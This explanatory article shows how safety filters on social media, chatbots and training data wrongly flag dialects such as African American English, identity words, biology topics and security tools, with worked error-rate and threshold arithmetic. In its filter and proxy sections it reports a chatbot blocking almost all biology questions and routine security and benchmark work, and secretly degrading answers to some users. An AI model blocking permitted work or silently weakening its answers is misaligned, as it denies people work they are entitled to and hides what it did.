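# AI safety filters that flag innocent groups, dialects and tools

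## How a safety filter works and what it means to penalize a proxy

A safety filter is an automated system that scores content or requests for how harmful they seem and triggers an action when the score is high. Social media companies run filters on posts, AI companies run them on what people type into chatbots, and language model developers run them on training text. Each filter has a target, which is the harmful content or conduct its operator wants to stop. The filter cannot measure harm directly, so it relies on features of the text. Some of these features are harmless in themselves but tend to appear near harm, such as a dialect, a word for an identity, a scientific topic or the name of a program. People whose text has such a feature can then lose a post, an answer or an account even though they have done nothing wrong.

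These systems now make a large share of moderation decisions. According to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), AI did about half of Meta's content review in June 2026, and the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on one safety classifier, reports that separate classifiers are becoming a standard layer around chatbots.

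### One message through a filter

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested the filters of image generators with pairs of prompts that ask for the same picture in different varieties of English. One pair asks for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on the sheets. One prompt is in Standard English, and the other, in African American English (AAE), begins "Black an' white photo, unmade bed all messed up". AAE, which some papers call AAVE, is a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak.

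Both versions went to NSFW-T, an open-source filter that screens prompts before the generator starts work. The filter uses a classifier, a trained model that converts the words into numerical features and combines those features into a score between 0 and 1. NSFW-T labels a prompt toxic if its score exceeds a threshold of 0.5. The Standard English prompt scored 0.07 and passed. The AAE prompt requested the same picture but scored 0.69, so the filter labeled it toxic.

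Many filters have more than one stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design for Google's Gemini models in which a classifier that uses little compute scores every request. Only requests whose scores fall in an uncertain range between two thresholds get a second judgment from a language model, which uses more compute.

The operator chooses the threshold and can change it without retraining the filter. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). A higher threshold leaves up more posts, both harmless and harmful.

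The response to a high score is also a separate choice. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post on Facebook or Instagram is hate speech, and a different system determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. Meta also counts strikes against accounts and restricts or disables them. A chatbot company can refuse the request or use a fallback, which means handing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback with Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models.

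The user may then be told that the filter has acted. When Claude switches models, the user sees a message saying so and a label showing which model wrote the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first silently degraded its answers to people who asked for help with training frontier language models, and dropped this practice after a backlash. Users can't contest a silent downgrade because the worse answer looks like an ordinary bad one.

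The last step is appeal, which varies the most between companies. Users of Meta's platforms can appeal action against a post or an account, and Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. A Claude user can edit the message and retry, or send feedback. Anthropic uses this feedback to narrow its filters, so it may help later users more than the person who sent it.

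### The three places where filters sit

On social media, the filter judges something a person wants others to read, and a wrong flag can block it or reduce how many people see it. Smaller sites often use a classifier run by another company. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial services, from Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, that take text from a site and return a judgment. The providers disclose few details, so the site's owner usually knows little about the model.

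A filter on a chatbot or a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software for a user) judges requests for help, and a user whose request is flagged gets a weaker answer or none. This classifier is separate from the chatbot, which may also decline a request itself. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two, although Anthropic's programming interface reports both as a "refusal" and adds a category that identifies the classifier responsible for a block. A complaint that "the AI refused" may therefore concern either mechanism, and retraining one will not fix the other. Anthropic runs its checks on everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that somebody else wrote can cause a user's request to be blocked.

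Filters on training data work before a model exists. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. The filter first checks each document against a list of blocked terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training set. The rest go to a classifier that estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted content, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. The team deliberately erred toward removing too much. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the main training set.

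When a filter removes a document from training data, no one receives a notice or can appeal. The removal changes the text the model learns from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters, some meant to remove toxic text and others to select for language or quality, on web documents that a classifier had sorted by dialect. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove documents labeled as African American dialect than those labeled as mainstream. Human readers found no features of the dialect in many of the documents the classifier had assigned to it, so the result is better evidence of the gap's general direction than of its size.

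The three settings have different stakes but use overlapping technology. Achara and Chhabra (2025) point out in *Watching the AI Watchdogs* that the same kind of classifier moderates social media and guards language models. They worry that in both uses it may class content from minority users as unsafe more readily than content from the majority.

### Counting the errors

A filter is right when it flags a harmful item (a true positive) or lets a harmless one through (a true negative). It is wrong when it flags a harmless item (a false positive) or misses a harmful one (a false negative).

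Kim and colleagues gave NSFW-T 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety of English. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positives) | 1,587 | 1,952 |
| Harmful, missed (false negatives) | 629 | 264 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 374 | 777 |
| Harmless, passed (true negatives) | 2,026 | 1,623 |
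| True positive rate | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| Precision | 80.9% | 71.5% |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, which is 1,587 of 2,216 for Standard English. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 374 of 2,400. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 1,587 of 1,961. The last two are easy to mix up. A false positive rate of 32.4 percent for AAE means that a harmless prompt in AAE has roughly a one in three chance of being flagged. The share of AAE flags that are wrong is a different figure, 28.5 percent.

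Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. In this test the base rate was 48 percent because the researchers chose the mix. Where harmful prompts are rarer, the same filter with the same two rates would have lower precision.

The AAE column has more correct flags as well as more wrong ones because NSFW-T scored AAE higher whether or not the content was harmful. It did not become worse at spotting harm in AAE. A language model wrote the dialect versions, so their meaning might have differed from that of the originals. To check, the researchers had a different model translate them back into Standard English and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity.

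Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not distinguish between flagging harmless items and missing harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of language models on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmless. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, at 83 and 85 percent. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27 percent of the harmless items and missed under 8 percent of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6 percent and missed 25 percent.

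All of these figures depend on what the operator sets the filter to catch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts a flag as a false positive only when the content falls outside the filter's scope, which includes much legitimate professional research that could also serve a weapons program. The company therefore doesn't count it as an error when an honest virologist's question falls within that scope and triggers a fallback. Outside the scope, the company adds a safety margin of content that is very probably harmless but that the filter blocks on purpose to catch more harmful content. Flags in this margin count as false positives even though the company intended them.

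### Over-blocking and penalizing a proxy

Every filter with a false positive rate above zero over-blocks, which is a nuisance and sometimes worse. Errors that fall disproportionately on particular people are a different problem. Suppose two filters each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless messages. The first makes its mistakes at random, so anyone who sends twenty harmless messages can expect about one wrong flag. For the second, one harmless message in ten is in a certain dialect, and the filter flags 32 percent of those and 2 percent of all others. A speaker of the dialect who sends twenty harmless messages can expect about six wrong flags, while everyone else can expect less than one. This difference compounds if the platform counts strikes against users.

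Like the second filter, a filter penalizes a proxy when its wrong flags fall mostly on people who share a harmless feature, because its classifier or rules treat that feature as a sign of harm. In the bedroom photograph example, the feature is a dialect. It can also be an identity word. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services often rely on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, so a harmless remark about Black people starts with a higher score. A topic can be a proxy too. Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a patient asking about lab results could end up with a weaker model. Tools can be proxies because defenders and attackers use many of the same ones. Anthropic aims its security filter at exploits, malware and attack tooling, but warns that people doing routine security work should also expect high fallback rates. *Claude's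 Benchmark Problems* reports an extreme case in which independent testers found that tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark fell back to another model 100 percent of the time.

A single wrong flag isn't enough to tell which of the two problems caused it. Hu gives the example of a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, which Llama-3.1-8B flagged. The model flagged 85 percent of all the harmless items in the test, so it might well have flagged this sentence even without the reference to an identity. Showing that a feature is responsible requires changing only that feature and comparing the scores.

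Kim and colleagues concluded that the filters respond to features of the dialects themselves rather than to unfamiliar text in general. They added random typing errors to the Standard English prompts until a standard measure of text similarity placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, and the errors did not reproduce the effect. The pattern across dialects is consistent with their conclusion. NSFW-T's false positive rate rose by 28 percentage points for Chicano English, hardly changed for Indian English and fell by more than 7 points for Jamaican English, which a general tendency to flag nonstandard text would not easily explain.

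### Two senses of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this field. A proxy for the target is a feature that a filter treats as a sign of harm because the two occurred together in its training data or its rules. A proxy for a protected trait is a neutral feature that stands in for a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, for which the law forbids or restricts discrimination. African American English (AAE) can be both, because a model may treat it as a sign of toxicity and a court may treat it as a proxy for race.

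An experimenter can test whether a classifier treats African American English as a proxy for toxicity by changing a prompt's dialect while keeping its meaning the same. If the score changes, the classifier is using the dialect as a proxy. The experimenter doesn't need to know who wrote the prompt or whether any Black person has ever used the filter. The remedy is also technical. When Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier on equal amounts of text from each dialect, the gap between dialects went away.

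Whether African American English (AAE) is a proxy for race depends on who uses it and on how the law defines a proxy. Deas and colleagues describe it as a variety used by many, but not all, members of the African American community, and by some people outside it. A filter's false positive rate for AAE is therefore not the same as its false positive rate for Black users. Estimating the second from the first requires knowing who writes in AAE on the service in question and how often. Legal theories also differ on what makes a feature a proxy, so a strong correlation with race may be enough under one theory but not another.

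When a filter uses words like "pathogen" as a proxy for its target, the biologists it wrongly flags have a real grievance, but being a biologist is not a protected trait. A filter can also burden a protected group when its inference is statistically sound. If a slang term appeared mostly in threats on some platform, and mostly one ethnic group used it, retraining on better data would not remove the inference. Members of that group who use the term innocently would still bear most of the wrong flags, and a court could still ask whether the operator had a sufficient reason to impose them.

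## How training data teaches a filter the wrong signal

Developers train a classifier on thousands of texts with labels such as "toxic" or "harmless", without giving it a definition of harm. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Anything in a text that helps predict a "toxic" label can raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with harm. A dialect or an identity word can become a predictor because of the texts developers collected, the way people labeled them, or the rules developers wrote.

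### Skewed samples

The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit behind the moderation service Perspective. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked comments as toxic if they were rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

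The team traced this to word frequencies. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the probability that a comment with the word is toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P(toxic) × P("gay" | toxic) / P("gay")

The base rate, or the share of all comments that are toxic, was 9.6 percent in the team's test sample. If the training comments had the same base rate, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic would be 0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005, or about 0.58. In a set of 100,000 comments, 9,600 would be toxic and 500 would contain "gay". Of those 500, 288 would be toxic and 212 would be harmless.

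The same calculation gives very different results for other terms. The published frequencies are rounded, so the figures for rare words are rough.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
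| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

"Black" is close to the base rate and "heterosexual" is below it. A word's risk depended on how often people on those pages used it in attacks.

To test whether the imbalance was the cause, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages containing the most skewed terms, taken from Wikipedia articles that they assumed were harmless. They matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and a classifier can also treat shortness as a sign of toxicity. A control version got the same number of random passages. The targeted passages reduced the total variation in false positive rates between terms by 29 percent, while the random ones slightly increased it. Overall performance hardly changed. The imbalance therefore explains a good part of the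 problem, though much of the variation remained.

This experiment measured false positives on template sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", which contain little besides the identity word. Real comments give a classifier more information. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large test set of real online comments and still found bias in public models.

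In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (2022), Panda, Kobren and colleagues trained BERT, a newer language model, on the same Wikipedia comments. It flagged nearly every harmless template sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual". On real comments, its false positive rate for "homosexual" was 8.2 percent, compared with an average of 3.6 percent across identity terms. The better model was still biased, but the templates greatly exaggerated how often that bias would affect people.

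### Labels that depend on who reads the text

Balancing the sample would not help if the labels were wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech classifiers. Online workers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. Sap's team used a tool to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), then compared the estimates with the labels. In the smaller collection, AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the larger collection, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

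Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3 percent of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. It also missed 7.9 percent of the white-aligned tweets that raters had found offensive or hateful, but only 1.1 percent of such tweets in AAE.

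These rates treat the raters' labels as correct. If a rater wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the tweet counts as a correct flag. The real gap could therefore be larger.

Dialect is also only a rough guide to an author's race, so the team ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. One classifier labeled tweets by African American authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. Nobody had rated these tweets for offensiveness, so this comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups post offensive tweets equally often.

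Sap and colleagues tested whether raters marked AAE as offensive because they misread it, using 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of workers. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat the dialect as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged the third group to think directly about the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

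| What raters were told | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one in personal offense among raters who were told the dialect. Everyone read the same words, so the "offensive" labels depended partly on what raters assumed about the speaker. The experiment doesn't show which answers were right. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

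### Keywords and swear words

Developers also have to find harmful examples, which are rare. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that abusive language makes up 0.1 to 3 percent of tweets. A random sample would contain very little of it, so researchers often search for suspicious words instead. The smaller of the two tweet collections began with a search for 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. Only 17 percent of its tweets were labeled harmless, compared with 54 percent in the larger collection.

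A search like this collects tweets from anyone who uses the listed words casually. It can also pick up reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. The collection's labels add to the problem because the "offensive" category covers any tweet with profanity, even if it hurts nobody. A classifier trained on this data therefore sees few examples of swearing labeled harmless.

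Filters trained this way rely heavily on particular words. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and the African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95 percent. AAE speakers commonly use "ass" this way for emphasis, without intending an insult.

Harris and colleagues measured how much of the dialect effect comes from swearing. They trained one BERT classifier on each tweet collection and applied both to AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

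| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "offensive" | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Smaller collection, "hate" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Larger collection, "hate" | 27.9% | 5.5% |

After rewording, the second classifier dropped most of its "hate" labels, but the first still labeled nearly two thirds of the tweets offensive. One classifier labeled the reworded tweet "Nah you my man bruh" offensive and the other labeled it abusive, though it contains no swear word. Imperfect rewording may explain some of the remaining flags, since in a manual check of 50 tweets, only 78 percent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

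The team also tested whether grammar had an effect. Tweets with AAE constructions, such as "he be working out" (he works out regularly), got much the same labels as AAE tweets in general. But the researchers didn't compare them with Standard English versions, so they can't rule out an effect of grammar. The AAE tweets also lacked reliable hate speech labels, so the percentages are flagging rates, not false positive rates.

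Swearing can also distort tests meant to measure dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined a popular set of AAE tweets paired with Standard English translations. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its translation. The translators had also corrected punctuation and removed emoticons. A classifier that scores such pairs differently might therefore be responding to profanity or informality rather than dialect. But swearing can't be the whole explanation, because the image filter labeled the AAE request for a photograph of an unmade bed toxic even though it contained no swear word.

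### Written rules and synthetic examples

A written rule can put a proxy into a filter without any training. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a refined version of the HateBase word list over a sample of web pages. The five terms it matched most often were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". That list would match both a history of the slave trade and a wedding announcement.

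Developers now also generate training data from written rules. They describe what is forbidden and what is allowed, have a language model write examples of both, and train a classifier on them. This reduces the need for keyword searches and hired raters, but what the classifier learns to flag depends on which examples the language model writes.

If all the forbidden examples are about making a pathogen more dangerous and the allowed ones are about cooking and travel, a classifier can score perfectly in training by flagging everything about microbiology. To prevent this, the allowed set needs examples close to the boundary, such as a student asking how a vaccine works. It also needs variety in how people write. If every harmless example is in Standard English, training does nothing to stop the classifier from treating another dialect as suspicious.

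An overly broad rule causes a similar problem, even when the classifier follows it correctly. If the rule forbids everything that might help an attacker, the language model will write "harmful" examples that an honest researcher could have written, and the classifier will learn to flag them.

Synthetic test sentences can understate or exaggerate these errors. The BERT classifier flagged nearly all template sentences containing "homosexual" but only 8.2 percent of harmless real comments containing the word. A developer who tests a filter only on synthetic text could misjudge its error rate by a similar margin.

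### Why training keeps the shortcut

Training rewards a classifier for reducing its average error, and a shortcut can do that while being very unfair to a small group. On the 500 comments with "gay" from the calculation above, a classifier makes 288 mistakes if it passes them all and 212 if it flags them all. Flagging them all therefore gives a lower average error, even though it flags 212 harmless comments.

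The same logic applies when a classifier outputs a score instead of a decision. If the word is the only clue, the most accurate score is 0.58, which is above a threshold of 0.5.

A better classifier would use the rest of the sentence to tell the harmless comments from the attacks. But getting all 212 right would raise accuracy across the 100,000 comments by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the classifier could do well overall without learning the difference. Dixon and colleagues argue that their classifier could use context, but that the data contained too few harmless examples to force it to.

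A filter can therefore have high overall accuracy and still flag every harmless sentence that contains a particular word. BERT was about 96 percent accurate on the template sentences, even though it flagged practically every harmless one with "gay" or "homosexual". The test covered about 50 identity terms, and roughly half of the sentences for each were harmless. Misclassifying all the harmless sentences for two terms lowers accuracy by only about 2 percentage points (2/50 × 1/2). A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have little reason to suspect a problem.

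### Why deleting the word or trait is not enough

Removing authors' race from a filter's input is usually pointless because the input never included it. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues tested received only the text of a tweet, yet they flagged tweets by African American authors more often because the words carried enough information about the author to produce the difference.

Deleting identity words from training data can also fail. Panda and colleagues replaced every identity word in the Wikipedia comments with a blank before training BERT. On template sentences, the average false positive rate across identity terms was 7.7 percent, compared with 7.3 percent without the change.

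Panda's team suspects that the cause is BERT's earlier training on large amounts of general text, where it learned which words tend to appear together. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" often appeared near abusive slang and words such as "homophobia" and "sexuality". With "gay" blanked out, the classifier could still learn to associate these nearby words with toxicity. BERT already linked them to "gay", so the association could carry over when "gay" appeared in a new sentence. This fits earlier work the team cites, in which deleting identity words did reduce bias in models without general training.

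Blanking out identity terms along with the words that most often accompanied them cut the average false positive rate to 1.8 percent without reducing accuracy. Blanking out words at random had no such effect. On real comments the improvement was smaller, from 3.6 to 1.7 percent. In a second task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, blanking out gendered words alone was enough to narrow the gap between men and women.

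For a dialect, it's hard even to know what to delete. Harris and colleagues removed swear words, the most obvious candidates, but many of the flags remained.

### How filtered data affects the next model

Filters on training data can pass these errors on to the next model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The makers of C4 had dropped every page containing any word from a blocklist originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

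The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect tool classed as AAE and 32 percent of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for white-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of these that the researchers read, 36 percent of the pages mentioning "gay" and 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

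Deas and colleagues found the dialect tool's labels unreliable. In C4, native speakers found features of AAE in 45 percent of the pages with the tool's lowest confidence scores, but in only 23 percent of those with its highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42 percent figure therefore partly reflects vocabulary associated with Black culture rather than AAE itself. However, a separate tool that detects grammar showed that the blocklist had reduced every AAE feature the tool measured.

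African American English (AAE) was already scarce in C4 before the blocklist was applied, so the list was not the main reason for the scarcity. Pages classed as AAE made up 0.11 percent of the collection before filtering and 0.07 percent afterward.

Filters can also remove text about some groups more often than text about others, regardless of who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of well-known people in sentences that five harm filters would delete. The filters generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. The other four filters removed less than 1 percent of mentions for every group, so their gaps between women and men were under one percentage point.

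*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared language models trained on C4 with and without the pages that Perspective scored as toxic. Filtering increased loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for every kind of text tested, but more for AAE tweets than for white-aligned ones. Filtering also created some gaps that hadn't existed before. The unfiltered model was almost equally good at predicting text about male and female actors, but filtering made it worse at text about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering increased loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

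*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) confirmed the pattern for AAE and for text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". It also found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of AAE text. The models in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* had at most 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

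Filtering training data also affects the next classifier when developers build it on a model trained on the filtered text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text were the least likely to produce toxic language but also the worst at recognizing it. Removing the least toxic text instead produced the models that were best at recognizing it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found a smaller decline in recognition. Neither result shows whether wrong flags on African American English increased.

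A second round of filtering with Perspective could do more harm than the first, because it would mostly remove false positives. After strict filtering, human raters judged most of the model's outputs with very high Perspective scores to be harmless. Of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

Filtering less may make a model easier to control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a model's training data. The model produced more toxic text but also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers used that representation to steer its output, the model became less toxic than models trained on cleaner text. This worked only up to a certain proportion of toxic data.

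Outsiders can rarely check how far this applies to current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer publish the filters they used or the text they removed.

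## How thresholds and base rates turn a weak signal into many wrongful flags

A classifier that has learned a shortcut gives some harmless messages too high a score. The number of people this affects depends on the operator's threshold and on how common harmful messages are. When they are rare, as abuse is on Twitter, even a filter with low error rates can produce more wrongful flags than correct ones.

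### A count of one million messages

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100,000 are in a dialect and the rest in Standard English. In both groups, 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95 percent of the harmful ones. It wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages in Standard English and 3 percent of those in the dialect.

| | Standard English | Dialect | Total |
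|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 899,100 | 99,900 | 999,000 |
| Harmful, flagged | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless, flagged | 8,991 | 2,997 | 11,988 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 3.1% | 7.3% |

For every harmful message this filter catches in Standard English, it wrongly flags between 10 and 11 harmless ones. In the dialect, it wrongly flags between 31 and 32 for every harmful message caught. Dialect speakers send a tenth of all messages but receive a quarter of the wrongful flags.

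Precision is low in both groups mainly because harm is rare. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, make the same point about defenses against impersonation on calls. They imagine a defense that stops 90 percent of attacks and leaves 99 percent of legitimate calls alone. If 1 call in 100 is an attack, 47.6 percent of its interventions are correct. With the same defense, the figure falls to 8.3 percent if 1 call in 1,000 is an attack, and to 0.9 percent if 1 in 10,000 is.

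Overall figures make the filter in the table look better than it is. Its accuracy is 98.8 percent, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.9 percent. Its false positive rate is 1.2 percent overall but 3 percent for the dialect. Some operators choose a threshold to cap the overall false positive rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a way to do this for a phishing filter, using a set of emails known to be legitimate, and notes that the cap is not guaranteed to hold for subgroups.

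A threefold gap between groups can also arise from ordinary differences in text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that several filters each flagged 1 percent of 10,000 benign prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of benign prompts from a second collection, which had a larger share of English and many placeholders for personal details. An operator who sets a threshold on one population can't assume that the error rate will hold for another.

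### When a small chance of harm is enough to block

An operator may still have good reason to run a filter with low precision, because a miss can do far more damage than a wrongful flag. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless message and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

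p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) derived a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the value that the image filter NSFW-T uses. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 percent.

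Suppose a word raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 5,000. That is 0.02 percent, about twice the threshold, so under the rule the filter should block every message that contains the word. Out of 5,000 such messages, one is harmful. If a wrongful flag does one unit of damage and a missed harmful message does 10,000, blocking them all does 4,999 units and letting them all through does 10,000. Blocking does less damage even though 4,999 of the 5,000 users are innocent. Anthropic uses similar reasoning for its safety margin in biology, where the company says misuse could be catastrophic.

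The word in this example multiplies the chance of harm by 200. Where harm is more common, a much weaker signal is enough to put a message over the same threshold. If 1 message in 15,000 is harmful on average, a feature only has to double the chance.

The argument is sound only if the probability is right for the messages the filter actually receives. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the rule for a calibrated model, one whose scores match real frequencies. It also assumes that the base rate stays the same after training. Developers often break this second assumption by training filters on collections with an unusually large share of harmful text.

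Elkan showed how to correct a score when only the base rate changes. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, 9.6 percent of all comments were toxic, but a comment containing "gay" had about a 58 percent chance of being toxic. If only 1 percent of comments on another site were toxic, and the word appeared at the same rates in toxic and harmless comments as on Wikipedia, that chance would drop to about 11 percent. An operator who kept using the original score would overestimate the chance of toxicity about fivefold.

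The operator's estimates of harm also have to be right, but nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a precise-looking threshold can rest on a guess. In the example with the 1 in 5,000 word, the decision reverses if a wrongful flag does slightly more than twice as much harm as the operator assumed.

Even an operator who has correctly weighed wrongful blocks against missed harm should use all the evidence available. Suppose the rest of each message would clear 4,500 of the 4,999 innocent users but not the harmful one. Blocking the remaining 500 messages would wrongly block 499 users instead of 4,999 and catch the same harm. The rule can justify blocking a message for one word when nothing else is known, but it doesn't justify ignoring the context.

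### Who pays, how often, and for what

The cost rule adds up all harm, whoever bears it. In the million-message example, assume that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful flag. The filter prevents 950 misses, worth 19,000 units of harm, and causes 11,988 units through wrongful flags, so it looks worthwhile. For dialect messages alone, it prevents 1,900 units and causes 2,997. The filter does more harm than good on those messages, but the total doesn't show this. Some of the people the filter protects may be dialect speakers, so a full account would also need to track who benefits.

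Elkan's bank has a reason to weigh both errors, because it pays for fraud and risks annoying a customer. A platform may face a scandal or a lawsuit over a miss, while the user bears most of the harm from a wrongful flag. A platform that counts only its own losses will set C_FP too low, and its filter will flag too much. The harm also varies between users. Flores and colleagues make this point about cancer screening, where patients differ in how much they mind the side effects of unnecessary treatment. Similarly, a weaker chatbot answer might be a small annoyance to one person and make another lose a day's work.

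The simple rule also treats each decision as separate, but the same person can receive many wrongful flags. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who collects five strikes, and two users each send 100 harmless messages. Each message has an independent chance of being wrongly flagged, which is 1 percent for the first user and 3 percent for the second. The first user then has about a 0.3 percent chance of suspension, and the second has about an 18 percent chance. A threefold difference in false positive rates therefore makes the second user about 50 times as likely to be suspended.

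The errors aren't independent. Someone whose job or nickname triggers the filter will trigger it repeatedly, while another speaker of the same dialect may never be wrongly flagged. The dialect's average rate of wrongful flags would then understate the burden on the people most affected.

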